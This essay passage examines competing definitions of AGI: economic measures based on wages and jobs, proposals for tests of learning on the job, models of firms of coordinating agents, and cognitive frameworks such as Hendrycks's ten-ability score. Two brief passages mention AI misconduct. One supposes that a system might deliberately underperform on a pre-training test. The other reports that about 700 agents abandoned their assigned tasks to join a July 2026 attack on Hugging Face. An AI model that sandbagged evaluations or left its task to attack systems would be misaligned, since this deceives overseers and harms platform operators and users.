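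The experiment is good evidence against the view that such training teaches only one job. But the gain on Toolathlon was about seven extra tasks, and the trained model still failed nearly three-quarters of the benchmark. Eleven of the tasks involved online shops, so some of the work resembled its training. It succeeded only 8.3% of the time on tasks in Notion, a note-taking program. The researchers work for Surge AI, which sells training environments. They tested one model and didn't compare their realistic shop with a simpler one, so they can't yet say which features of the shop produced the transfer.

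Other results point the same way. *AgentMercury* (2026) reports that training on automatically generated business environments improved a small model in seven of eight domains of unfamiliar office work. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a much larger model whose score on held-out tasks from APEX-Agents rose from 16.1% to 27.3%. Held-out tasks may be new tasks in a familiar job or tasks from a job the model has never practised, and only the second kind tests whether skill carries over to another occupation. The kind of practice also matters. A founder of a company that builds training environments told Barber and Denain that mathematics problems are easy to produce but that training on them transfers less well to other abilities.

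All these experiments measure skill after training, not whether practice made the model a faster learner. A model that checks its work more carefully will do better on its first day at a hundred jobs, but it may improve no faster than before during its first month.

### Learning after release

Developers usually stop changing a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, before they release it. The released model can still learn from its context, the text it can take into account at once, and can leave notes for later sessions. Amodei describes learning from context as a somewhat weaker and shorter-term version of human learning on the job. He estimates that a million tokens, or fragments of words, can hold days of human learning.

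He thinks this may be enough for many purposes. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, rarely complain that it hasn't spent a year at their company, because it can read all the company's code in one session. Patel objected that programming is unusual, since so much of what a programmer needs to know is already in the code. His video editors spend months learning his tastes and those of his audience, and much of that knowledge isn't written down.

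Current models also don't always use the information available to them. Hong and colleagues, for example, found that Fable 5.1 failed to match Epoch AI's house style. A more useful test would measure how much the model's second and third attempts improved after criticism.

By June 2026, some products were learning from their users. Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* gives the example of Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers and learns which ones they accept. It handles over 400 million requests a day, all with the same goal. Patel had not seen a model learn different things for different users from use. A single session may contain plenty for a person to learn from, but changing a model's weights takes far more data.

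He describes one possible solution, called on-policy self-distillation. A model works for a week and builds up a long record of what happened. Developers then train a copy without that record to make the same predictions as the experienced model. If this works, the copy keeps the lessons without needing the record. A more speculative idea is for the model to build simulations of its workplace and practise in them. In February, Amodei told Patel there was a good chance of solving learning on the job within a year or two. Patel had guessed that human-level learning of this kind might take another five to ten years.

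For a test of general intelligence, it doesn't matter whether a system stores what it learns in its weights, its context or a notebook, as long as it gets better at the job. But a system could do well in a week-long test and still be unable to keep learning for as long as an employee does. If a job produces 200,000 tokens of conversation and documents a day, a million-token context is full after a five-day week, and six months of the same work would produce about 25 million tokens.

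### Andrew Ng's test

The test that Ng proposed in January 2026, which he calls the Turing-AGI Test, includes a training period. It has five steps.

1. A judge designs several days of work and keeps the plan secret from the test subjects.
2. Each subject, either an AI or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a browser and Zoom, but no webcam.
3. The subject trains for the job, for example as a call centre operator.
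4. The subject does the work, such as taking calls, and receives feedback along the way.
5. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

This test avoids several faults of other tests. The subject doesn't have to win bids or build up ratings, so market conditions can't lower its score. Developers can't tune a model to the questions because they are secret, and a judge who suspects a weakness can design a job to expose it. The subject also has to produce useful work. By contrast, Ng recalls that imitating human typing errors helped programs fool the judges in the Loebner Prize, a competition based on the original Turing test.

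But Ng's example of customer support shows how hard it is to surprise a well-prepared system. Surge AI's fictional shop simulates that job. A model with thousands of hours of practice at it could ignore the training period, take the calls and pass, so the test wouldn't measure its ability to learn even if the judge had kept the plan secret.

The human standard is also unclear. If the AI is compared with someone who has answered calls for ten years, a few days of training may be too little for any newcomer to match them, however intelligent. The comparison is fair if the human is a professional who is equally new to the job. Ng gives the human subject the same training as the AI, which suggests he means a newcomer, but his pass mark, "as well as a skilled human", could refer to either.

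Ng doesn't specify who the judge should be. A developer's employee would have a conflict of interest, and so would someone whose company sells training data to that developer. Even independent judges might keep choosing familiar office jobs, the jobs developers are most likely to have prepared for.

He also doesn't say how many jobs the test should include. If a system passes 10 out of 10 randomly chosen jobs, examiners can be 95% confident only that it would pass at least 74% of the jobs on their list. That minimum rises to 90% after 30 passes out of 30, and to 95% after 59 out of 59. Thirty four-day jobs would take 120 days in sequence, though copies of an AI could do them all at once. The human comparisons would be the expensive part. These figures also apply only to the list the examiners drew from, so results from a list of 40 kinds of office work would tell us little about the rest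 of the economy.

Ng hopes the test will give developers a clear target, but he also complains that they tune models to published benchmarks. A famous test of remote work would give them another reason to pay for models to practice every kind of remote work.

### Rules for a test that measures learning

Examiners could correct much of this by keeping the choice of job secret as well as the questions. *The Agent's First Day* (2026) introduces Trainee-Bench, a benchmark that treats AI agents as "corporate interns" and tests how well they explore and improve. Trainee-Bench fills templates with random details to give each agent fresh tasks, but a developer could still train a system on similar tasks, as with the ARC puzzles. A stronger rule would require the developer to submit a finished system before independent examiners draw the jobs by lot. The examiners would have to retire each job afterwards,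 because a developer can see the tasks when the system runs on its own computers.

The list should include occupations that developers have had little reason to train their models for. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* found that, across 29 benchmarks, only 208 of 923 occupations had even one task with at least five prompts. The other 715 are reasonable candidates, although many involve physical work and developers may have bought private training data for some.

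Invented occupations offer better protection against preparation. Examiners could create an insurance office with its own software and claims rules, then make a second version whose rules contradict normal practice. A system that relies on what it already knows about insurance would do well in the first office and badly in the second. Human trainees would probably do somewhat worse in the second office too, so the examiners should compare the system's drop in performance with theirs. The invented office would have no real clients, but experts could help make its work as demanding as an ordinary job.

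Every subject should get the same manual, the same number of practice cases and the same hours of feedback. The developer's engineers should not be able to help once they know what the job is. In the macrophage example, a supervisor might show each subject 50 labelled slides and explain its mistakes on another 50. If engineers could collect 50,000 slides and build a special classifier, the result would depend on the engineers' ability to learn about macrophages.

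Finally, the test should score improvement. Examiners could test each subject before and after training and calculate how much of the possible improvement it made:

share of gap closed = (score after − score before) ÷ (100% − score before)

| Subject | Before | After | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that has practised the job | 80% | 82% | 10% |
| AI that learns quickly | 20% | 75% | 69% |
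| Human trainee | 25% | 70% | 60% |

With a pass mark of 80%, only the AI that learned almost nothing would pass. Judging by improvement reverses the order, but it can also mislead. A system might deliberately do badly at first, and one intelligent enough to work out the job from the manual would have little room to improve. Examiners should therefore publish the scores before and after, as well as the share of the gap closed. A high first score is impressive in an invented job, because practice at that job can't explain it, but in a call centre it may only show that the developer bought the right training data.

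The number of corrected cases allowed can still decide which system scores higher. One system might learn most of a job from 10 cases and then stop improving, while another needs 1,000 but ends up better. Scores after 10, 100 and 1,000 cases would show both how quickly each system learns and how well it eventually performs. The biologist's laboratory would probably prefer the first system, because the laboratory may change how it prepares slides long before anyone has corrected 1,000 of them.

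## What do wages and jobs measure besides ability?

A wage depends on the worker's skill, but also on how many people can do the work, how much others want it done and what the law allows. If any of these last three changes, a machine can start or stop meeting an economic definition of AGI while its abilities stay the same. This objection would remain even if examiners kept every job secret and scored only improvement.

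### When automation makes work cheap

Togelius, a computer scientist who has written a book about AGI, thinks that definitions like the one in OpenAI's charter undermine themselves, because once machines outperform people at most valuable work, that work will lose much of its value and people will mostly move to other work. A thousand years ago, nobody could have imagined earning a living as a rheumatologist or a management consultant.

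Suppose an economy pays 100 units in wages, and AI can do tasks worth 60 of them, which is most of the work by value. Companies selling AI then compete until the price of those tasks falls by 90%. Those tasks now bring in 6 units and the other tasks still bring in 40, for a total of 46. AI can now do 6 ÷ 46, or 13%, of the work by value, although its abilities have not changed.

That calculation assumes that customers buy the same amount of the cheaper work. They will probably buy more, which raises AI's share again.

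| Amount of the cheaper work that customers buy | Value of that work | Value of all work | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 6 | 46 | 13% |
| 3 times as much | 18 | 58 | 31% |
| 7 times as much | 42 | 82 | 51% |
| 10 times as much | 60 | 100 | 60% |

AI can still do "most" of the work only if customers buy nearly seven times as much of it. They might well buy that much more software, but few would buy that many more tax returns. Whether the AI counts as AGI therefore depends partly on how much of the work customers want.

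New kinds of work reduce AI's share further. If people who used to do the automated tasks find new work worth 54 units that AI can't do, the total returns to 100 and AI's share falls to 6%. Togelius finds it "preposterous" to claim that any technology would beat people at work they came up with in response to it.

Togelius's argument is convincing for a machine with a fixed set of skills, because people will move to work it can't do. But a machine that learned new jobs as readily as people do would follow them, and the argument gives no reason to think such a machine is impossible.

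### Fixing the tasks at a base year

A defender of economic definitions can solve the falling-price problem by freezing the list of tasks and their weights. If both come from 2025, an AI that can do 60% of the work by value keeps its 60% score however prices change later.

The score still depends on the year. Togelius imagines taking a large language model to the distant past, along with a computer and a big battery. It could give advice about farming, but it couldn't sow a field, milk a cow or build a boat, and a poor economy can support only a few advisers. The model might score 2% with a base year of 1025. A collection of modern farm machines might do most of the work of 1025 and almost none of the work of 2025. Choosing 2025 makes sense for forecasting AI's effects on today's economy, but changing the year changes the scores without changing either machine's intelligence.

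A frozen list also loses value as a test of generality because it excludes jobs that appear after the base year. Those jobs are useful tests because nobody could have prepared a system for them in advance. Examiners could add a separate score for a yearly sample of new jobs. A system that scored 90% on the 2025 list and 10% on jobs invented since then would be very important to the economy but not very general.

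### Pay can fall without any loss of skill

Freelancers have already seen the market value of their skills change. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. They scored each category of work by the share of its tasks that a language model could speed up substantially, then compared high- and low-scoring categories before and after ChatGPT's release.

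In the most exposed categories, freelancers' profiles, education, work history and ratings together became about 7.8% less useful for predicting whom clients would hire, while the hourly rate became slightly more useful. Cheaper workers won 3.2% more contracts than the earlier trend predicted, and 7.9% more between mid-2025 and early 2026.

Translation was the most exposed category. Experienced translators were still as skilled after ChatGPT came out, but their skill became less scarce, and clients grew less willing to pay extra for it. The comparison with less exposed categories rules out explanations that affect all of Upwork equally, such as a general slowdown, but not some other change that affected translation and writing more than photography. Still, the timing makes AI the most likely cause.

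Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale, models the limit of this process, where AGI makes it feasible to do all economically valuable work with computing power. As computing power grows, wages move towards the value of the computing needed to reproduce a person's work. Suppose reproducing an hour of a lawyer's work takes $40 of computing. A lawyer who charges much more than that will eventually lose clients to the machine. If the computing later costs $4, the lawyer's hourly wage falls towards $4, although neither the lawyer nor the machine has become less able.

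Restrepo also finds that labour's share of national income falls towards zero. Weighting tasks by human wages would then mean weighting them by a tiny and shrinking part of the economy.

### Work that nobody pays for

Wages and job counts also leave out a lot of unpaid work. Suppose two neighbours each stay at home without pay to look after their own toddler. If they swap toddlers and pay each other $30,000 a year, the economy gains two jobs and $60,000 of paid work, although they do the same work as before. Under an economic definition of AGI, a machine's ability to look after toddlers would count only after the swap.

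Physical work is often poorly paid too. Nearly everyone can clear a table or fold a shirt, so employers don't have to pay much for these tasks, however hard it is to build a robot that can do them. Employers pay more for abilities that few people have. Almost all people share general intelligence, if it exists, so wages are a poor guide to how much of it a task requires.

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) cites the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield's examples of human flexibility, which include finding one's way around a neighbourhood, bargaining at a market, bringing up children and managing a household budget. People do most of these things without pay.

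Wages are also a poor measure of the ability to learn. A four-year-old can learn a language but earns nothing, and university students usually pay to learn. Employers pay mainly for skills people already have, so the efficient learning that Chollet identifies with intelligence has little market value until it produces a useful skill.

A narrow system can be very valuable. If a program that can only choose which adverts to show raises annual sales of $200 billion by 1%, it brings in an extra $2 billion a year, as much as 40,000 workers earn at $50,000 each.

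Defenders can repair part of this by counting unpaid work too. Suppose an adult does 35 hours of paid work and 25 hours of unpaid work a week, and AI can do 60% of the paid hours and 10% of the unpaid ones. That is 23.5 of the 60 hours, or 39%. This AI would meet a definition that requires "most" work if only paid hours counted, but not if unpaid hours counted too. Weighting by hours also avoids putting a price on a parent's time. But it still leaves out learning, because the hours a child spends learning to talk are neither paid nor unpaid work.

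### Who decides what counts?

Choosing which tasks to include is partly a political decision. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, like "health". Calling a machine intelligent describes its behaviour and implies that such behaviour is good. They argue that OpenAI's charter treats work without market value as less valuable, and that leaving out physical tasks ranks the mental above the physical. Such choices can influence which systems companies build and whom those systems serve.

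This criticism also applies to definitions that aren't economic. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find similar choices in Chollet's definition and in that of Morris and colleagues. They accept values in a definition as long as people can see and dispute them, and they say OpenAI's definition is perhaps the most explicit about its values. A defender could reasonably answer that "economically valuable" at least shows readers what the definition leaves out.

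Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that definitions of AGI mostly suit the economic arrangements of the people trying to build it, and give the $100 billion profit threshold as an example. In their view, the promise of AGI is a cover for abandoning the social contract, because politicians and executives can present a future machine as the answer to homelessness or climate change instead of dealing with those problems now. They advise anyone who hears about the promise or threat of AGI to ask which social or political problems the speaker wants to conceal.

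Part of their argument is outdated. They describe chatbots as proficient only at predicting words, which doesn't explain how a language model could match professionals on 99 varied freelance projects. But their point about interests doesn't depend on that description. A company that decides what AGI means can also decide when to announce it, and investors and regulators may act on the announcement.

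Aguilera Briones accepts that a self-interested person may still propose a good definition, but compares such a definition to a safety standard written by the company it regulates. Outsiders have reason to distrust that standard even if its technical content is sound. As a remedy, Aguilera Briones proposes an audit of who wrote the definition, who gains if a system passes, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can check it and who may revise it.

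OpenAI's charter would do poorly in such an audit. OpenAI wrote the definition and would gain prestige from meeting it, and the charter doesn't say who would certify that it had been met. The expert panel in the 2025 agreement with Microsoft would have provided an independent check, but it lasted only six months. These problems give outsiders a good reason to choose the tasks and weights themselves, though they don't show that paid work is a bad measure of intelligence.

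### Why employers may not use a machine that can do the job

Another problem with definitions that count replaced jobs is that employers can take years to give a machine a job it is already able to do. Cost is one reason. Suppose an AI bookkeeper costs $500,000 to install and saves $20,000 a year for each human bookkeeper it replaces. A company with 200 bookkeepers recovers its money in less than seven weeks, but a company with five needs five years and may reasonably decide not to install it.

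Laws can bar an AI from a job it is able to do. If only a licensed professional may sign a document, an AI that prepares it perfectly still needs a person to sign it. If parliament repeals that rule, the number of jobs that AI can take may rise suddenly, even though the AI has not changed.

Liability can keep a machine from being hired even when it makes fewer mistakes than a person. Suppose a small company needs a contract checked, and a serious mistake would cost it $1 million. A lawyer charges $3,000, misses such a mistake once in 500 contracts and has insurance that covers the loss. An AI costs $100 and misses one in 1,000, but nobody will insure it. The AI is cheaper on average, even after adding $1,000 for the expected loss, but one miss would bankrupt the company, so it hires the lawyer. If an insurer then offers to cover the AI's mistakes for $1,500 a contract, the AI becomes the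 better choice. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) treat the institutions such markets will need as an open question.

Trust also takes time to build. A bank might want three years of good results before it lets an AI approve loans without supervision, even if the AI was good enough on the first day.

Employers can also react to AI too early. Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) reported that uncertainty about AI's abilities and effects had made companies hesitant to hire full-time knowledge workers. If an employer leaves a job vacant because it expects AI to do the work next year, employment falls before AI has done any of that work. Employment data can therefore overstate what AI can do, as well as understate it when adoption is slow.

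In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) argues that nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. The keynote draws on research into how earlier technologies spread. His Princeton team studies what matters for the use of AI agents besides capability. He worries that the public takes rising benchmark scores to mean that agents will soon take everyone's jobs.

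His framework applies unless something breaks the historical pattern, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He takes that possibility seriously but doesn't expect even that to end human work suddenly.

If Narayanan is right, a generally intelligent machine could go decades without meeting a definition based on adoption. His argument is about how quickly AI affects the economy, so it gives no reason to doubt that such a machine exists or soon will. The delay would also vary by occupation, since a programmer can try a new tool the day it comes out, while a hospital may need approval, training and new equipment. The order in which occupations adopt AI is therefore a poor guide to the order in which AI became able to do the work.

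### Tasks and jobs

Most jobs combine tasks that AI can do with tasks that it can't, or that people don't want it to do. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) examines 921 occupations covering 148 million American jobs. According to the paper, AI may be able to do many of an occupation's tasks without eliminating the occupation, because customers want to deal with a person, an institution needs someone to hold accountable, or the work requires physical presence. Lower costs may also increase demand so much that employment grows.

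Suppose AI takes over 60% of the working time in an occupation with 1,000 workers. Each worker spends 40% as long on a case, so can handle 2.5 times as many. If the number of cases stays the same, the occupation needs 400 workers. If lower prices triple the number of cases, it needs 1,200. The same AI can therefore cut employment by 60% or raise it by 20%, depending on how many cases customers bring.

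The kind of work that AI takes over can affect pay as much as the amount. SmarterArticles reports that the consulting firm PwC analysed more than a billion job adverts and sorted occupations by how AI changes the expertise they require. Advertised pay has risen 37% since 2021 in occupations such as radiology, where AI takes over routine tasks and leaves people with more demanding ones. It has risen 26% in occupations such as software development, where AI takes over expert tasks and the remaining work becomes less demanding. Yet AI that can do expert tasks is presumably more capable than AI that can do only routine ones. Someone who judged AI only by pay in the occupations it had entered would see growth in both groups and might conclude that AI could do very little.

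Some jobs also include work that isn't on any task list. A receptionist may notice that a regular visitor looks ill, or remember which two clients shouldn't meet in the lobby. An AI that could answer calls, book appointments and greet visitors would do every listed task but not the whole job. Counting tasks can therefore overstate how much of a job AI could do. If the remaining work keeps the job from being eliminated, counting eliminated jobs can understate what AI could do.

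### What happened to freelance work?

Crowd platforms should show adoption sooner than most workplaces, because their contracts are short and clients don't have to dismiss anyone. Siddiq and Zhang found that demand in the most exposed categories on Upwork fell by about 7% over more than three years, a modest decline given how much language models improved in that time.

*Work at the Frontier*, a study that OpenAI and Upwork released on 10 November 2026, found that demand was shifting between kinds of freelance work. Clients were asking for AI in more kinds of project and combining tasks in new ways. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) summarises the results for AI-related work, adjusted for the type of work and the month.

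| Measure | AI-related work compared with other work |
|---|---|
| Budget for fixed-price projects | About 52% higher |
| Hourly rate in job adverts | 1.5% higher |
| Hours worked in the first 90 days of an hourly contract | About 41% more |

Freelance work involving AI appears much more valuable than other freelance work when value is measured by project, but about the same when it is measured by the hour. The most natural explanation is that AI-related projects are bigger, though the budgets and hourly figures come from different contracts. The figures are also only associations, so they don't show that adding AI to a project increases its budget. Clients with large budgets may be more likely to ask for AI.

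These payments go to people, many of whom presumably use AI. An earnings test would record no income for the AI, though it may have done much of the work. A count of replaced jobs might even show AI creating work. Both results could be accurate, but neither would measure how much of a project the AI could have done alone.

### One agent or a whole firm

Some economists think that measuring what one AI can do alone is the wrong way to predict its effects. In *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (2026), an essay for Google DeepMind, the economists Alex Imas and Andrew Koh and their co-author Legg argue that the economy will change when AI agents become good at working together. In a summary, Imas calls the solo AI agent "the wrong economic object" because organisations are what compete in an economy.

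Their accompanying paper, *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), separates two abilities. Competence is skill at particular tasks, such as coding. Coordination is the ability to work well with others, for example by communicating clearly and following shared norms. The paper uses them to define four stages of AI:

- **Minimal AGI** at least matches the average person, working alone, in competence and coordination.
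- **Supercompetent AI** beats every person at every task, but groups of it still become less efficient beyond a certain size.
- **Supercooperative AI** has no such size limit, but doesn't beat the best person at every task.
- **Artificial superintelligence** beats every person at every task and at coordination, and has no size limit.

An example in the paper has an economy with two tasks, coding and writing. Coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers score the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores, which punishes weakness in either task:

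competence = 2 ÷ (1/coding + 1/writing)

A coder working alone has a competence of 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at each task and has a competence of 5. Coordination, which the model scores separately, determines how large a firm can grow before extra workers make it less efficient:

best firm size = 1.75 ÷ (1 − coordination) − 1

| Coordination | Best firm size |
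|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 |
| 0.95 | 34 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Doubling competence doubles a firm's output but leaves its best size unchanged. Small improvements in coordination have little effect at first but a very large effect near the threshold of 1.

The example also shows how much wages can change while ability stays the same. The economy starts with six coders and then gains six writers, two coordinators who are bad at coding and writing but good at coordination, and finally minimal AGI.

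| Who is in the economy | Coder's wage | Coordinator's wage | People with jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coders | 1.49 | – | 6 |
| Coders and writers | 4.13 | – | 12 |
| Coders, writers and coordinators | 4.15 | 2.41 | 14 |
| The same people and minimal AGI | 2.90 | 1.30 | 14 |

The coders' wage nearly triples when writers arrive and falls by 30% when AI arrives, although the coders' skills stay the same. The coordinators would come last on any test of individual skill, yet they earn almost ten times what they could earn outside these firms. No one loses a job to minimal AGI, so it would score zero under a definition based on replaced jobs. Even just past the threshold for superintelligence, the coders and writers still have work, because their wages fall far enough to make them worth hiring.

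In another version, people can earn more elsewhere, so they leave sooner when wages fall. When AI's coordination rises just past about 0.85, the number of coders and writers with jobs drops from twelve to zero, even though much larger improvements before that point eliminated none of their jobs.

Imas and colleagues chose the formulas behind these numbers to illustrate their argument, and they stress that the scenarios aren't forecasts. The evidence that coordination holds AI back today is suggestive. Imas and colleagues cite 2025 studies in which teams of AI agents failed at 41% to 87% of their tasks, but models have improved a lot since then. They also count the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a breakdown of coordination, because the agents responsible had abandoned their assigned tasks. But about 700 agents joined the attack, which suggests they could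 coordinate quite well on something their developers didn't want.

Coordination is also a real ability, so a test that examines agents only one at a time may miss part of general intelligence. A trial in which an agent has to run or join a team would measure coordination. Judging AI only by what organisations achieve, however, risks overstating how general the individual systems are. In the paper's example, the mixed firm is good at both tasks although every coder and writer in it is bad at one. Similarly, a firm of specialised AI systems could do a wide range of work without any of them being general.

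### What a feasibility-based definition escapes

A definition based on feasibility avoids most of the obstacles to adoption. Examiners can test an AI on last year's accounts and have accountants judge the results without anyone having to change a licensing law, insure the AI or dismiss a bookkeeper.

Cost still matters if machines must also be cheaper than workers, whose wages AI itself may push down. The coders in the example could beat minimal AGI on price at 2.90 but not at 4.15. Examiners can keep cost from affecting the measure of ability by reporting the two separately.

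A definition based on feasibility still has the falling-price problem unless it also fixes the weights at a base year or requires AI to do every task. Fixed weights leave out new work, and requiring every task would fail an AI that could do 99% of them.

Some abilities are hard to test without adoption. A two-week trial can't show whether an AI therapist could keep a patient's trust for two years, and a hospital won't let an AI operate on patients just to test it. Adoption may also make AI more able. A system that handles real cases every day receives corrections that a banned system doesn't, so after five years the banned system may be worse at the job.

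The choice of tasks is still the hardest problem to avoid. Even in a perfectly fair trial, an AI that could raise a child but couldn't do anything employers pay for would score zero.

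## Do non-economic definitions of AGI do better?

Definitions based on mental abilities would give some credit to an AI that could raise a child, and their scores don't change when platform fees or licensing laws do. But whoever writes such a definition still has to decide which abilities count, how to weight them and which humans to compare the machine with. Developers can also prepare a system for a cognitive test, just as they can for a job.

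### Ten abilities from human psychology

The most detailed attempt is *A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors released in October 2025. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, they use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed by giving people many kinds of tests and finding which scores rise and fall together. They chose ten broad abilities, made each worth 10% of an "AGI score", and count only a score of 100% as AGI.

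| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around limited flights | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in order | 2% | 4% |
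| Long-term memory storage | Recall a shopping list from an earlier conversation | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Name a colour as quickly as possible | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

One version of the paper gives GPT-5 a score of 58%. In either version, the model's most serious gap is memory storage. GPT-5 could work with a long document in its context but kept nothing once the session ended. Hendrycks and his co-authors call long contexts and internet search "capability contortions", in which a strength in one area hides a weakness in another.

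*A Definition of AGI* describes a score of 100% as unlikely within a year. In August 2026 its project page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have no official score. Anyone can grade a newer model from the task descriptions, but two graders may reach different totals.

Hendrycks and his co-authors left specialised economic know-how out of their definition of AGI because a narrow technology can be worth a great deal. The iPhone, for example, has generated billions of dollars without being intelligent. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for machines that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

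This test would probably be harder for a collection of narrow programs to pass than a test based on a list of jobs, because it includes storing new information and solving unfamiliar problems. However, the task that is perhaps most like learning an unfamiliar job, working out an unstated rule from feedback, is worth only 1% of the total score. GPT-5 scored zero on that task.

### What the weights and the list leave out

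Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting all abilities equally. A slow system can still learn and reason, whereas one that retains nothing can't build on experience, yet each failure lowers the score by the same 10 points. Reynolds suggests basing the weights partly on how closely each ability tracks general intelligence in people. Reasoning would count for 14%, memory storage for 7% and speed for 6%.

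Applying all ten of Reynolds's weights raises GPT-4 from 27% to 30% and GPT-5 from 57% to 64%. This is odd because the proposal began with the problem of missing memory, yet GPT-5 now loses 7 points instead of 10 for being unable to store memories. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would give both models zero, because each has at least one score of zero. GPT-5's test results could therefore support an overall score of 57%, 64% or 0%, depending on how they are combined.

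None of these choices affects whether a system counts as AGI, because the weights make no difference when the pass mark is 100%, as in economic definitions that require "all" tasks. But the weights do change partial scores, so they matter to anyone who cites GPT-5's score as proof that it was more than halfway to AGI.

Reynolds also wants examiners to test systems again after a delay. For a released model with fixed weights, waiting a day should not affect its reasoning, unless its first score depended on material in its context. But the delay greatly affects whether the model retains what someone taught it the day before, which an employer would care about too.

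The choice of abilities is harder to defend than the weights, because it comes from studies of people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that psychologists already have a definition of general intelligence, which the debate about AGI largely ignores. They base it on the general factor, or *g*, a statistical measure of how people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. This pattern lets a psychologist learn a lot about a person from a few hours of testing. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories, a combination that in a person would suggest brain damage. Tests that rely on abilities being correlated may reveal much less about a machine with such uneven abilities.

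Obviously intelligent people can also fall short of 100% on this list. A well-educated adult who was born deaf, for example, could lose all 10 points for auditory processing and another 2 for auditory working memory.

### Google DeepMind's levels and profiles

In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed *Levels of AGI*, which rates a system's performance separately from its generality. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists the thresholds.

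| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | About equal to an unskilled person |
| Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than every human |

A general system has to reach the threshold for its level on most tasks, but a narrow one only in its own field. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, was therefore a narrow Virtuoso. The AI systems of about 2024 qualified only as Emerging AGI.

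"Most tasks" causes the same problem here as "most economically valuable work" does in OpenAI's charter. Suppose a system outperforms 99% of skilled adults on 60% of tasks and can't do the other 40% at all. It is a Virtuoso AGI if all tasks count equally, but not if the tasks it fails carry more than half the weight. According to *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), Morris and co-authors have since defined "jaggedness" as superhuman performance on some aspects of a task and subhuman performance on others, and argued that it complicates any simple notion of generality.

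Google DeepMind's newer framework, by Burnell and colleagues, replaces the single level with a profile. It divides cognition into ten faculties, such as perception, attention, learning, reasoning and social cognition. For each faculty, examiners would calculate the share of people that the system outperforms. The comparison group would be a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, instead of adults skilled at the task. That is a much lower bar, since a system could translate better than the median adult in this group but worse than the median translator.

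The two cognitive frameworks also differ on tools. Hendrycks and his co-authors treat internet search as a way of hiding poor memory. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and to give the human participants the same tools. They acknowledge that if a system can look up a historical event, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory. A model that keeps good notes might score zero for memory under Hendrycks's framework but beat most people under Burnell's.

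So far, the framework's only profiles are of imaginary systems. In March 2026 there were few good tests of learning, attention, social cognition or metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking), so Burnell and colleagues launched a public competition to create some. They also acknowledge that researchers have yet to show how each faculty relates to real-world performance. Paid-work benchmarks, by contrast, are clearly relevant to work, but how they relate to intelligence is unclear.

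### The argument that AGI is already here

In the Nature article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current language models are already generally intelligent by reasonable standards. They use a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They argue that people demand more of machines than of one another, since nobody expects an individual to be free of error, master every field or make revolutionary discoveries.

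According to Johnson's account for the University of California, Chen and colleagues propose three tiers of evidence rather than one decisive test. The first tier is ordinary conversation and literacy. In a 2025 experiment, judges identified GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual people. The second is expert performance, such as a gold medal at an academic olympiad and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few people achieve. Chen and colleagues conclude that the best models have reached the first two tiers, and that this is more than we ask of a person. They regard profitability as a possible result of general intelligence, not part of its definition.

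A gold medal in a mathematics competition is good evidence of wider ability in a teenager but weaker evidence in a machine, because the machine may have read most of the mathematics ever published and the teenager can't have. In *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) argue more generally that adding tiers of evidence doesn't help unless each test measures what it is supposed to, and that a score always reflects both a system's capacity and its exposure to the material. They consider this an unavoidable flaw in tests of what a system can currently do. That seems too pessimistic, since examiners can invent a game or an office that no system has encountered before.

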